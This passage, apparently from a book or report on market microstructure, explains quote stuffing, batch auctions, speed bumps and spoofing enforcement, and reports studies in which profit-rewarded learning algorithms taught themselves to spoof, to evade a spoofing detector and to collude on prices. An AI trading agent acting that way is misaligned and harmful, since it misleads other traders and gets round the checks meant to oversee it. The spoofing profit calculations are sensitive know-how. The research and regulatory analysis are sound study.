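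*Quote Stuffing* (Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness, 2016) relays two explanations of how a trader could profit from sending a burst of messages. One is that rivals have to process all the messages, while the sender can ignore them because it knows they mean nothing. The other is that the burst may make the exchange that receives it fall behind other exchanges, so its prices are briefly out of date and the sender can trade on the price difference.

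Jiading Gai, Chen Yao and Mao Ye looked for this in Nasdaq's data. Nasdaq's messages ran through six separate channels, and the first letters of a stock's ticker symbol determined its channel. A flood of messages in one stock could delay messages in other stocks on the same channel, but not on the other five. A trader who wanted to slow down trading in one stock could therefore send the flood in any stock that shared its channel. If traders do this, message traffic should rise and fall together among stocks on the same channel. There is no obvious economic reason for that pattern otherwise, since alphabetical order has nothing to do with a company's business.

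The clearest comparison is between stocks at the edges of the channels. If one channel ends with tickers beginning with B and the next starts with C, the last B company and the first C company are neighbours in the alphabet, but their messages don't compete for the same capacity. At these edges, the three economists found an abnormal correlation of 4.74% between a stock's traffic and that of its own channel. When stocks changed channel, the correlation with the old channel fell by about 3%. They also found that after Nasdaq made its system faster, the ratio of cancellations to trades rose from 26:1 to 32:1 and liquidity did not improve.

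The edge test and the channel changes are good evidence that sharing a channel has a small effect on message traffic, but weaker evidence of deliberate congestion. A trading firm might run one computer for each channel, and its algorithms for the stocks on that channel would then speed up and stall together without anyone intending it. The rise in cancellations also has ordinary explanations, such as market makers updating their quotes more often when they can react faster.

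Egginton and colleagues counted bursts directly and found them on every trading day of 2010. Over 74% of the securities listed on US exchanges had at least one that year. During bursts, trading costs and short-term volatility were higher than usual and liquidity was lower.

In *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality*, Gao and Mizrach (2017) flagged a minute as quote stuffing only if it had at least 500 high-frequency cancellations and the number of high-frequency messages was 30 standard deviations above the stock's average for that minute over the previous 22 days. They also dropped any stock that Reuters had written about on the day before, the same day or the day after. Even with these strict criteria, they found an average of 673 episodes a day on Nasdaq in 2008, with a peak of 917 a day in 2011, spread over 273 securities. From 2013 to 2016, the average was about 30% of the 2008 level, or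 roughly 200 a day.

The decline may be partly an effect of the definition, which compares each burst with the stock's own recent history. If bursts become common in a stock, its standard deviation rises and the next burst is less likely to qualify. But the counts again show that cancellation ratios reveal little about quote stuffing. In the same data, the ratio of cancellations to trades rose from 28 in 2008 to 84 in 2013, while the number of episodes fell.

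In the minute after a quote-stuffing episode began, the median Nasdaq spread was 23.4 basis points, compared with 20.0 in the same minute of the previous day. Spreads and volatility also rose on other exchanges. Trading increased, and HFTs accounted for more of the liquidity-taking. Gao and Mizrach conclude that quote stuffing harms the market, but a comparison with the day before can't rule out that something else caused both the burst of quotes and the wider spread, such as a large order or a sudden move in a related share, neither of which Reuters would necessarily report.

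Their evidence on delays bears more directly on the supposed purpose of quote stuffing. American exchanges send their quotes to a central system, the Securities Information Processor, which publishes the national best bid and offer. Faster traders buy data directly from each exchange. In 2015 and 2016, it took about 80,000 extra messages across Nasdaq to slow the central system by one millisecond, but only 268 high-frequency cancellations in a single stock were associated with the same delay for that stock. One millisecond is at least a hundred times the typical winning margin in the London speed races.

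Traders can profit from a gap between the two sources of prices. In January 2017, the SEC fined Citadel Securities $22.6 million over two algorithms that exploited such gaps when handling retail orders, though nobody accused the firm of causing them.

These studies establish that the bursts happened and that market conditions were worse around them, but they have no evidence of the senders' intent, so none proves that anyone was trying to slow rivals down. Egginton and colleagues point out that two algorithms responding to each other's quotes can produce a burst that neither owner planned. Gao and Mizrach mention a theoretical model in which market makers post fleeting orders simply to manage their risk. Better evidence would require knowing who sent each burst and whether the same firm profited from the delay. Without that, quote stuffing is best regarded as a strategy that the rules make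 profitable and that some firms may have used, though there is no good estimate of how often.

### Smaller ticks, batch auctions and speed bumps

In the letter that accompanied the University of Illinois draft, Ye suggested a trial of a smaller tick for low-priced, heavily traded stocks. The SEC was then planning the opposite, a trial of a five-cent tick for small companies, which Ye expected to bring more high-frequency market making and more trading on inverted exchanges. The half-cent tick that the SEC adopted in 2024 and has since postponed is closer to his proposal. In the earlier example, a half-cent tick would let makers quote 1.5 cents, and there would be no surplus to queue for. (The SEC's version would miss that particular share, whose two-cent spread is too wide to qualify.)

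A tick can also be too small. If anyone can get ahead of a waiting order by offering a price a hundredth of a cent better, traders have little reason to post early. Some economists have worried that HFTs would do this to slower traders. In Yao and Ye's data, however, slower traders were more often alone at the best price in stocks with a small relative tick. Those data come from a market with a one-cent tick, so the result may not hold for a much finer one. A smaller tick also wouldn't stop sniping.

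Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, then matches them at a single price. Orders at the clearing price share the available quantity in proportion to their size, and arriving first in the interval gives no advantage.

Suppose the interval is a tenth of a second and the maker is ten microseconds slower than its rivals. The maker now loses the race only if the news arrives in one particular ten-microsecond stretch of the interval, a 1 in 10,000 chance. Even then, the rivals have to outbid one another in the same auction, so most of the gain goes to the maker as a better price. Delaying a rival by a few microseconds would also gain a trader almost nothing. But sharing trades by order size gives makers a reason to post bigger orders than they want to fill, at least where a coarse tick keeps them all at the same price.

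The main drawback of batch auctions is that nobody can trade between them. Aldridge reviews a model by Du and Zhu in which the best auction frequency depends on how news arrives. If news comes at scheduled times, auctions should match the schedule, but if it comes at random, they should be much more frequent than the news, because traders otherwise can't respond promptly. In Aldridge's own simulations, a continuous public order book produces 52% more welfare than batch auctions, partly because even the most urgent traders have to wait half an interval on average. Shorter intervals reduce that wait, so the result is a stronger objection to long intervals than to intervals of a tenth of a second.

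European exchanges already run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but these are a poor test of whether auctions would set good prices on their own, because they take their prices largely from other markets. In a 2019 review, the European securities regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions were tied to reference prices from elsewhere, and about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market.

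Taiwan's stock exchange is a more informative case. It traded mainly through batch auctions, shortened the interval between them from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and switched to continuous trading in 2020. Aldridge reports that a study of the shorter intervals found better market quality overall but mixed effects on how accurately prices reflected information. A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues found that the switch to continuous trading significantly improved liquidity and price efficiency for small and medium-sized companies, but improved price efficiency only marginally for large ones.

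These results are evidence against batch auctions, at least slow ones. Taiwan's five-second interval was 50 times longer than a tenth of a second, and hundreds of thousands of times longer than the winning margins in London, so abolishing it removed far more delay than is needed to stop sniping. The pandemic also made 2020 an exceptionally volatile year, which complicates comparisons of before and after. Although the market as a whole became more liquid after the switch, individual investors did worse than before in the shares of smaller companies, and a larger part of the gains went to fast traders, as one would expect from the argument about speed races.

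A speed bump is a less drastic remedy. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. If cancellations are delayed equally, the speed bump doesn't change who wins a race between a maker and a sniper. It mainly protects orders whose prices IEX adjusts itself, because the exchange can reprice them while the sniper's order is delayed.

Other exchanges have proposed delaying takers' orders but not cancellations. A delay of a few hundred microseconds would be plenty, given the winning margins of 5 to 10 microseconds in London. But it would also let makers withdraw while an ordinary investor's order was on its way, making the displayed quotes less reliable. An industry commentary in Markets Media objects that people who hedge with futures need to be sure of trading at once, and that the same fast firms still dominate the venues with speed bumps. It gives no figures for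 the second claim, which would be weak evidence against speed bumps even if true. They are meant to make sniping less profitable, and the same firms could be dominant as makers. Speed bumps also leave time priority in place, so makers would still race for the front of the queue.

Some blockchains, which are shared public ledgers that record transactions in batches called blocks, came to use a different priority rule. On Ethereum, transactions waited in public view to be included in a block, and those who assembled the blocks generally put the highest fees first. Philip Daian and co-authors described how bots watched for profitable trades and then bid against one another in fees to get ahead. The bots were competing for much the same profits as the snipers in London, but they paid for position with fees instead of buying faster equipment. Controlling the order of transactions has since become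 a business, and Aldridge calls the result an institutionalised form of the front-running that batch auctions were meant to remove. The transactions in a block are recorded together, but they still take effect one after another, at prices that depend on their place in the sequence. Batching orders therefore doesn't end the competition for position unless everyone in the batch trades at the same price.

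## Displayed orders and spoofing

Other traders can see a waiting order before it trades, and many treat it as information. If the waiting buy orders are for far more shares than the waiting sell orders, they expect the price to rise and adjust their own quotes. An order can therefore be useful to its owner even if it never trades.

Spoofing means posting orders that one intends to cancel, in order to mislead others about supply or demand. A market maker who cancels a stale quote isn't spoofing, because they were willing to trade when they posted it. Fleeting orders are defined by how briefly they last, and traders use some of them only to search for hidden orders. Quote stuffing relies on the number of messages and would slow rivals down even if nobody looked at the orders. Spoofing can work with a single order left in place for several minutes, but only if other traders see it and believe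 it.

The legal definition of spoofing is broader. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act amended the law on futures trading to ban "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". According to *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), the CFTC's guidance lists overloading a quotation system and delaying other people's trades among the possible motives, so quote stuffing can legally count as spoofing.

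### How a displayed order moves the price

*Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?* (Brogaard, Li and Yang, 2023) gives an example in which the best bid is $99, the best offer is $100, and a trader wants to buy for less than $99.

1. The trader posts a genuine bid at $98.75.
2. The trader then posts a much larger offer at a price between $99 and $100, so that it becomes the best offer without trading immediately.
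3. Other traders think somebody is in a hurry to sell and lower their quotes. The price falls, and someone sells to the genuine bid at $98.75.
4. The trader cancels the large offer.

The risk is that somebody accepts the large offer first, in which case the trader has sold a lot of shares while trying to buy a few. We can write the calculation in the same way as the maker's profit:

**spoofer's expected profit = (price move × genuine shares) − (chance that the large order trades × loss if it does) − expected penalty**

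Suppose the large order moves the price by 3 cents, the genuine order is for 1,000 shares, and the spoofer loses $200 if the large order trades. The gain is $30, so without a penalty spoofing is profitable on average when the chance of that loss is below 15%. An expected penalty of $10 per attempt lowers that threshold to 10%.

The spoofer also has to decide where to put the large order. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes how an order closer to the best price affects the market more but is also more likely to trade. In the model in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020), spoofing is most likely at some distance from the best price, and it becomes more likely the more strongly prices respond to an imbalance between buy and sell orders. A spoofer would do best in a market where distant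 orders, which hardly ever trade, influence other traders as much as close ones do.

### Korea stops publishing the total

The Korea Exchange (KRX) used to run a similar market, publishing the total quantity waiting on each side of the book, including orders far from the current price. The exchange stopped publishing this total during continuous trading on 2 January 2002, according to KRX's *Publication of Quotation Information*, and expanded the display to the ten best prices on each side, with the quantity at each.

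The same page contains a sample order book with a best bid of 10,550 won and a best offer of 10,600 won. The ten best bids total 20,000 shares and the ten best offers total 12,040. Suppose there are no other orders, and a spoofer adds a bid for 60,000 shares at 9,500 won, about 10% below the best bid.

| | Shares bid for | Shares offered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spoofer's bid | 20,000 | 12,040 | 1.7 |
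| After it, if the exchange publishes the total | 80,000 | 12,040 | 6.6 |
| After it, if the exchange shows ten price levels | 20,000 | 12,040 | 1.7 |

Under the old rule, this bid quadrupled the number of shares that buyers seemed to want, at almost no risk. Under the new rule, it would appear on screen only if it were at 10,100 won or more, where a price fall of a little over 4% could fill it. The exchange still publishes the sum of the ten levels, and a spoofer can still distort it, but only with orders that might trade.

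Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, studied the Korean spoofers using the exchange's complete record of orders and trades, which identified individual accounts. They looked for orders that had little chance of trading but gave a false impression of an imbalance in the book. About half of these orders accompanied day trading. Spoofers tended to target small companies with low share prices, volatile returns and less transparent management, and they made substantial extra profits. Spoofing orders became far less frequent after the disclosure rule changed.

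In an earlier study, *Manipulative Orders in Korea Stock Exchange* (Park, Lee and Jang, 2004), two of the same economists and a third colleague found that about 1% of all orders met their definition of manipulative orders, meaning orders submitted to move the price without a real intention to trade. Most were bids. They earned about 2.5% more on the money invested than normal trading did, which is very large compared with the spreads market makers earn (a one-cent spread on a $20 share is 0.05%). Stocks with more of these orders had more volatile prices, and a smaller fraction of their orders traded. Both the proportion of manipulative orders and their effect on the market declined after the rule change.

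The disclosure change is a plausible cause because it removed the feature that made distant orders useful. But it applied to the whole market on one day, so no unaffected stocks were left for comparison, and the exchange never reversed it. The measured fall may also overstate the decline in spoofing. Both studies looked for orders that were unlikely to trade or not meant to, so a spoofer who responded to the new rule by bidding closer to the market would have been harder to recognise.

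Extra profits also continued after the change, and Park, Lee and Jang concluded that traders still had an incentive to spoof. We would expect this if the new display made spoofing riskier but not useless, since other traders could still see and react to large orders at the ten best prices.

The new display doesn't seem to have hurt ordinary traders much. *Effects of Transparency Regime Changes on Large/Actively Traded Stocks* (Khil, Park and Shin, 2012) examined four changes to the exchange's display of orders. Liquidity improved slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount, and traders cancelled fewer orders. The study sampled the ten largest and ten most actively traded stocks, whereas spoofers preferred small companies, so it could easily have missed a larger benefit there.

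The Korean case is evidence about disclosure rules but provides little evidence about algorithms, because the spoofers were account holders in the early 2000s and a person could have placed such orders by hand on an ordinary trading screen.

### Why distrust doesn't end spoofing

Spoofing should limit itself somewhat, because traders who know that many displayed orders are fake should stop reacting to them, which would make spoofing unprofitable. *Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) tests this argument in a model where everyone knows that spoofing happens.

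In the model, a market maker trades with a series of anonymous traders, some of whom know whether the asset is worth a lot or a little. A trader who wants to buy can first place a sell order, cancel it, and then buy. The market maker knows this trick, but other traders cancel sell orders for ordinary reasons, and it can't tell their cancellations from the spoofer's. Since the cancelled order might have been sincere, the market maker lowers the price a little, and the spoofer buys at a discount. If nobody ever cancelled honestly, the market maker would ignore cancelled orders and spoofing would earn nothing.

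In a simplified example, an honest cancelled sell order justifies lowering the price by 3 cents and a fake one justifies no change. If a third of cancelled sell orders are fake, the market maker lowers the price by 2 cents, so a spoofer who buys 1,000 shares gains $20 instead of the $30 they would gain if the market maker trusted every order. More traders take up spoofing until the gain is no larger than the expected penalty. This happens when a third of the cancelled orders are fake if the expected penalty is $20 per attempt, and when two thirds are fake if it is $10.

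Distrust of displayed orders reduces the profit from spoofing but doesn't eliminate it, and honest traders bear some of the cost. The market maker learns less from their orders, faces worse adverse selection and widens the spread. Prices also become more volatile, because spoofing pushes them away from the asset's value and they later return to it. Williams and Skrzypacz conclude that penalties can be worthwhile even when everyone understands how spoofing works.

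The model implies that in markets with free cancellation, spoofing increases when traders cancel more often for legitimate reasons, because a spoofer's cancellation then looks less suspicious. HFTs who never spoof can therefore make spoofing easier for others.

The model also predicts that spoofing is most common when an intermediate proportion of traders are informed. If very few are informed, orders hardly move prices. If most are, someone who cancels a sell order and then buys stands out, because an informed trader would have no reason to switch from selling to buying. For simplicity, the model uses orders that trade immediately instead of limit orders, so it shows that spoofing can persist even when traders suspect it, but not how common it should be on a real exchange.

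### Six tests for spoofing

Brogaard and colleagues tried to measure it. They had records from several Canadian trading platforms for 127 stocks between May 2010 and July 2011, with codes that let them follow each trader's orders. They drew on American court cases to design six tests, and counted an order as spoofing only if it passed all of them:

1. The trader eventually cancels it.
2. It improves on the best price on its side of the market.
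3. The trader posts it within a second after a presumed genuine order in the opposite direction.
4. It is larger than the genuine order.
5. The trader cancels it within a second after the genuine order trades or is cancelled.
6. The trader makes no trades in the same direction as the suspected order during the second in which it is posted.

The average stock had 128 spoofing attempts a day, of which 5 succeeded, meaning the genuine order traded. Spoofing was most common on days when a stock's prices were moderately efficient, which fits one of Williams and Skrzypacz's predictions.

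Some of the 128 attempts are probably honest market making. A market maker who posts an offer and a slightly larger bid, then withdraws both because of news, could pass all six tests. Even a successful attempt might be honest, since a market maker whose offer trades will often cancel its bid to post a new one at a better price. Brogaard and colleagues checked for this by measuring two-sided market making separately. It was associated with better market conditions, while their spoofing measure was associated with mostly worse ones, so the tests can't be detecting only market making. The tests also miss some spoofing. They exclude any fake order that trades by accident, and the distant bids that spoofers used in Korea would fail the second test.

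The evidence that legal risk deters spoofing is stronger. About 46% of the companies were also listed in the United States and so were subject to American law. In the five days after the SEC announced legal action over market manipulation, spoofing fell in these stocks compared with those listed only in Canada. A general change in Canadian trading would have affected both groups, so the legal risk probably caused the difference.

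The three economists used these falls to estimate spoofing's effects on markets, and found that it increases volatility, widens effective spreads and makes prices less efficient. This estimate requires the extra assumption that the announcements affected trading conditions only through spoofing, but they may also have discouraged other kinds of manipulation.

### The American ban

According to *Learning Not to Spoof*, the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020. The largest ended in a $920 million settlement with JPMorgan Chase, which had manipulated markets for precious metals and US government bonds over eight years (Williams and Skrzypacz). Criminal cases continue, and Appel reported another in June 2026 in *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing*.

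A smaller case from 2020 shows how simple spoofing can be. The CFTC (2020) found that Daewoo Securities, a South Korean brokerage, had spoofed the market for E-mini S&P 500 futures through a trader in its Seoul office. The spoofing lasted from December 2014 to April 2016 (Hamblin, 2020, *South Korean brokerage pays CFTC US$700,000 for spoofing*). The trader placed orders he did not want filled, placed a genuine order on the other side, and cancelled the first orders within seconds of the genuine one trading (Finance Magnates, *CFTC Fines Daewoo Securities $700,000 in Spoofing Case*). Mirae Asset Daewoo, which had since acquired the brokerage, paid $700,000 to settle the civil charges without admitting or denying them.

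The ban depends on the trader's intent, and many honest traders also expect to cancel orders, including market makers who post duplicate quotes on several exchanges. A federal appeals court distinguished spoofing from legitimate cancellations in the case of Michael Coscia, another futures trader accused of spoofing. Its examples of legitimate orders, which Williams and Skrzypacz cite, included fill-or-kill orders, which the exchange cancels unless they can trade in full immediately. A trader who places one wants to trade if that condition is met. By the same reasoning, a market maker with duplicate quotes is not spoofing, because it would accept a trade on any one of them.

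Order records show that a trader cancelled an order, but not whether the trader would have accepted a trade. An honest market maker may cancel about 97% of its quotes, so a high cancellation rate is weak evidence of spoofing. Investigators need either a pattern, such as a trader repeatedly cancelling large orders just after a small order on the other side has traded, or direct evidence of the trader's intent.

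When an algorithm places the orders, regulators have to look for the intent of the people who wrote or ran it. The CFTC's guidance excludes reckless trading from the definition of spoofing. *Learning Not to Spoof* infers that the ban may not cover a program that learns to spoof without anyone intending it, and proposes written standards to prevent this.

### A Korean penalty that didn't require intent

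South Korea has tried a legal test that depends less on intent. Its law against price manipulation required proof of a purpose, such as luring others into trading, and investigators often couldn't prove one. Since July 2015, a rule on "market disturbance" has let the authorities fine conduct that distorts prices or is likely to mislead others, whatever its purpose.

In January 2023 the authorities used this rule to fine a high-frequency firm for the first time. The FSC's *SFC Imposes Penalty Surcharge on Overseas-based Financial Investment Entity for Market Disturbance* (2023) explained the penalty of 11.88 billion won but did not name the firm. Asia Business Daily identified it as Citadel Securities. The trades involved 264 stocks between October 2017 and May 2018, when the firm traded an average of more than 500 billion won a day in over 1,400 stocks.

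The firm's algorithm first bought all the shares available at the best offer, then at the next best, and so on. It then posted bids in the gap this opened, creating a higher best bid, and cancelled them. In one example from May 2018, it sent 34 buy orders in a single stock, 19 to take the best offers and 15 as bids intended to fill the gap, and the price rose by about 3.5% in roughly a minute.

This differs from the spoofing in Seoul and Chicago. The firm really bought shares, and the FSC's account mentions no genuine sell order that profited from the rise. A program that had good reason to expect higher prices might also buy everything on offer and then bid for more. The regulators said the firm hadn't adequately explained how its strategy took account of the Korean market and hadn't supplied its source code, which could have helped them understand the strategy.

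In April, Park (2026) reported in *Financial regulator's sanctions tested by mounting wave of courtroom battles* that Citadel Securities had challenged the penalty and won in a lower court. The regulators appealed. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor quoted in the article, says regulators must establish intent, responsibility and causality very precisely in cases of unfair trading. If he is right, intent can still be part of the argument in court even after it is removed from the text of a rule.

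### Banning the conduct or changing the display

A ban and a change in disclosure reduce a spoofer's expected profit in different ways. The ban adds an expected penalty, equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The Korean disclosure change hid orders far from the market price, so they no longer moved the price. To be visible, a spoofer's orders had to be close enough to the market price that they might trade.

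The disclosure change affected every trader from the first day, and nobody had to investigate an account or prove a motive. However, it dealt with only one way of spoofing, while a ban can also cover new methods, including those that use two markets at once. Williams and Skrzypacz show that a trader can profit by placing and cancelling an order in one asset and then trading a related one. An exchange that monitors only its own orders might not notice this.

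An exchange could go further and hide the whole order book. Spoofers could then no longer mislead traders with displayed orders, but honest traders would lose the information in the book, and investors would find it harder to judge what a large trade would cost. Showing only ten price levels was a compromise that removed the least reliable part of the display.

The cancellation rules that exchanges have considered for other reasons would do less against spoofing. With a fee of one cent a message, posting and cancelling a large fake order would cost two cents, while the gain in the examples above was $20 or $30. The honest market maker in the earlier example, which updates its quotes all day, would pay $8 a minute. A minimum time before cancellation would make a fake order near the best price riskier, but it would also prevent honest makers from quickly cancelling stale quotes. It would have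 made almost no difference to the distant bids in Korea, which were safe from being filled however long they waited.

Better identification of traders would make a ban easier to enforce. Along with the 2023 penalty, the Korean authorities announced that high-frequency traders would have to register with the exchange, which would give each of them a code for monitoring their trades. The codes will be more useful against spoofing that is easy to recognise. A huge bid 10% below the market is easy to notice, whereas a large order near the best price that disappears within a second looks much more like ordinary market making. The disclosure change pushed spoofers to place orders closer to the market price, which made spoofing riskier but probably also harder to prove.

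## What learning algorithms discover without being told

The Korean account holders who spoofed in the early 2000s chose to do it, and people wrote most of the trading strategies that exchanges have had to deal with since. A firm can also give a program only a goal, such as profit, and let it work out its own strategy.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a numerical reward, and it gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought the most reward over time. Economists mostly study Q-learning, a simple version that keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term reward. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random.

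### A trader that learned to spoof

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to model what encourages a trader to spoof. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd gave a Q-learning program ordinary trading actions and rewarded it only for profit.

His simulated market had 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 traded at random around a private valuation, 500 bought or sold when the price differed from their valuation, and ten were fast traders that predicted price moves from the waiting orders. The learner could buy immediately, post bids slightly below the current price, cancel them, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was the gain or loss on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message it sent.

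After ten simulated days of training, the program was spoofing despite the small message charge. A separate detector, trained to recognise spoofing, gave its behaviour an average score of 0.755 out of 1, while a hand-written honest strategy scored zero. The program made between $24,000 and $121,000 a day on average, depending on the size of its bids, compared with $517 for the honest strategy. Most of the program's money came from the ten fast traders.

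A second learner that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing made about $405 a day and never spoofed. It could neither leave orders waiting nor cancel them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cancellation.

Byrd then gave a learner the full set of actions but reduced its reward whenever the detector recognised spoofing. Its average score fell to 0.072 and its profit to about $20,000 a day. That was still about 40 times the honest strategy's profit, and the fast traders lost about 50 times as much to the learner as to the honest strategy, so the learner may have found another way to exploit them. Byrd acknowledges that the method only discourages behaviour that the detector recognises.

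The fast traders in his market were also easy to fool, because they kept reacting to displayed orders no matter how much they lost. In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, traders partly discount suspicious orders, so a learning algorithm would earn less from spoofing.

### When real order books reward it

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, used Nasdaq data on six large companies from April 2023 to examine whether real markets would reward spoofing. For Cisco, they compared times when the best bid was for more than twice as many shares as the best offer with times when the imbalance was reversed. Immediate buy orders arrived more than 12 times as often when the bid was larger. A trader who can make the bid look larger in this way can therefore sell sooner.

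The three economists calculated the best strategy for a market maker that wants profit but dislikes holding a large position, rather than training one particular algorithm. Any algorithm that learns the best strategy would end up with the same one. For each of the six companies, the best strategy at some level of risk tolerance included posting a large order on one side of the book and then an order on the other side, to benefit from other traders' reaction.

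The model also identifies conditions under which an algorithm would not learn this:

- A market maker that strongly dislikes holding shares never does it, because the large order might trade.
- The behaviour stops paying as the spread approaches zero, because trading immediately then costs almost nothing.
- The large order has to change the imbalance reliably. For most of the companies, the result survives if the order fails to do so 20% to 50% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it may break down at failure rates between 4% and 20%.

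Their definition of spoofing is broad. In the Amazon example they examine in detail, the market maker prefers to have the large order filled, because it can then quickly sell the shares at a profit. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, calls the wider behaviour "manipulation" and reserves "spoofing" for orders that the market maker would rather not have filled. By that definition, the Amazon example isn't spoofing, and the American ban, which depends on an intent to cancel, might not cover it.

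These results are predictions from a model fitted to market data, and no algorithm in the study traded on Nasdaq. But they suggest that Byrd's result wasn't due only to his artificial market.

### Learning to keep prices high

Two learning algorithms can also affect each other. Collusion is conduct that jointly benefits sellers or buyers by keeping prices away from the competitive level, with or without an agreement. Many economists use the word only when participants punish anyone who deviates. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) therefore uses "cooperation" for high prices among algorithms that have no memory and so cannot punish anyone.

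In the best-known experiment, from 2020, Emilio Calvano and co-authors had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing firms. Each program could see its rival's previous price. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts, without being told to cooperate.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the experiment and tested the punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price once, and compared what happened next in each version. The rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the firm that cut first lost money by doing so. A rival maximising only its current profit would have matched just 29% to 44% of the cut.

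*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports a similar result for speculators who know more than the rest of the market. Trading aggressively on that knowledge moves the price against them, so they earn more as a group if they all trade less aggressively. Q-learning speculators learned to do this without agreement or communication, through one of two mechanisms.

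One is the threat of punishment. When there is little random trading and prices are not very efficient, a speculator can tell from the price that a rival has traded too aggressively, and respond by trading aggressively too. The other is a learning error that all the speculators share, and it can keep profits high even when random trading hides what rivals do. It comes from the way Q-learning updates its estimates. Leaving out future rewards, the rule is:

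**new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)**

Suppose cautious trading always earns 5, while aggressive trading earns either 0 or 12, for an average of 6. A program starts with correct estimates of both and a learning rate of one half. One unlucky result lowers its estimate for aggressive trading from 6 to 3, so it switches to cautious trading. It updates only the estimate for the action it takes, so the wrong estimate stays at 3 unless a random experiment happens to correct it. A lucky result would raise the estimate to 9, but the program would then keep trading aggressively, and further results would soon correct the estimate. Underestimates of aggressive trading therefore last longer than overestimates. If every speculator underestimates it, they all trade cautiously and earn more.

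Tran and Yu found clear evidence of the learning error in a simpler market. With a moderate amount of random trading, two Q-learners went 86% of the way from competitive trading to what a cartel would do. When Tran and Yu made one learner trade more aggressively, the other didn't react, and the first profited. Programs designed to maximise only current-period profit traded even less aggressively, although the threat of punishment couldn't have affected their choices. With a tenth as much random trading, the rival reacted, but too weakly to make the aggressive trade unprofitable.

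*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) found that Q-learning market makers also charged more than the competitive price, even though they adapted well to adverse selection. The markup was larger when the feedback on their actions was noisier.

### Would it happen outside a simulation?

Learning of this kind can take a very long time. In one set of experiments, Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, ran each simulation for 20 million rounds, with one incoming buy order per round. Immediate buy orders for Tesla's shares arrived about 0.7 times a second in April 2023, so 20 million of them would take nearly five years. (The simulations used very small learning steps to match the theory closely, and a real firm could use larger ones.)

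A market maker finds out what a quote earns only when somebody trades, so sending messages faster doesn't speed up learning much. This weakens the suggestion in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* that high-frequency trading could make collusion emerge much faster in dealer markets than in online shops. Firms can speed up learning more by doing most of the training in a simulator, and Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas expect them to, since experimenting with real money is expensive. What the algorithm learns then depends on how the simulated rivals behave.

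Most experiments also pair copies of the same algorithm, whereas competing firms may use different ones. Cartea, Chang and Penalva found that even two identical Q-learners usually settled on different quotes, with one earning less than the other.

Chang (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, proves mathematically that simple learners can learn genuine collusion, including the punishments. The proof covers a class of repeated games that includes some markets in which firms choose how much to produce. The players need enough memory and patience, must rarely make mistakes, and must be able to see one another's actions. They then have some chance of learning to sustain any outcome that is better for each player than the worst the others could force on it. However, the proof doesn't establish that this chance is large, and the competitive outcome can be among those they learn.

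*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) extends the experiments to more realistic simulated markets for goods such as airline tickets, which sellers have in limited numbers and must sell by a deadline. A seller has little reason to cooperate just before the deadline, but learning algorithms can carry what they learned from one selling period to the next.

There is much less evidence from real markets. Chang describes collusion by learning algorithms as still theoretical. He reports a case from the European market in exchange-traded funds, where HFTs signalled who they were in an order book meant to be anonymous. Their behaviour fits a model in which they collude by not sniping one another's quotes, and share the profitable orders from small investors. But this could have happened without any algorithm learning to do it by itself.

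### What a smaller tick changes

Human dealers have kept spreads wide with the help of a coarse tick. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz found that Nasdaq market makers avoided prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which many people took as evidence of tacit collusion. Cartea, Chang and Penalva studied whether a coarse tick has a similar effect on learning algorithms.

In their model, two market makers repeatedly choose how far above the midpoint to offer shares, up to a maximum of 2. The lower offer is more likely to trade but isn't certain to, because of random delays. An algorithm doesn't see its rival's offer, only its own profit. Each maker's average profit is:

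**profit = own offer × e^(−μ × own offer) ÷ (e^(−μ × own offer) + e^(−μ × rival's offer))**

μ measures how strongly the better price attracts trades. Suppose μ is 2 and the tick is 1, so the makers can offer only at 1 or 2. The table gives the first maker's average profit.

| | Rival offers at 1 | Rival offers at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker offers at 1** | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| **Maker offers at 2** | 0.24 | 1.00 |

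If both algorithms offer at 2, neither gains by cutting to 1, because the extra trades don't make up for losing half the margin. If both offer at 1, neither gains by raising its price. Both outcomes are stable, and the starting point determines which one the algorithms reach. With the simplest learning rules, about 76% of starting points led to a price of 1 and the rest to a price of 2.

Now suppose the tick is one half. A maker can cut its offer from 2 to 1.5, which gives up only a quarter of the margin and raises its share of trades from 50% to 73%. Its profit rises from 1.00 to 1.10, so an offer of 2 is no longer stable. The paper's formula gives the stable offers for each tick:

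| Tick | Stable offers when both makers quote the same price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 1/10 | 1 and 1.1 |

With two makers, the stable offers always lie within a band two ticks wide. A smaller tick therefore limits how much the algorithms can overcharge, even if they don't reach the lowest stable price. Most of the benefit comes from the first few reductions in tick size, and very small ticks make learning slower.

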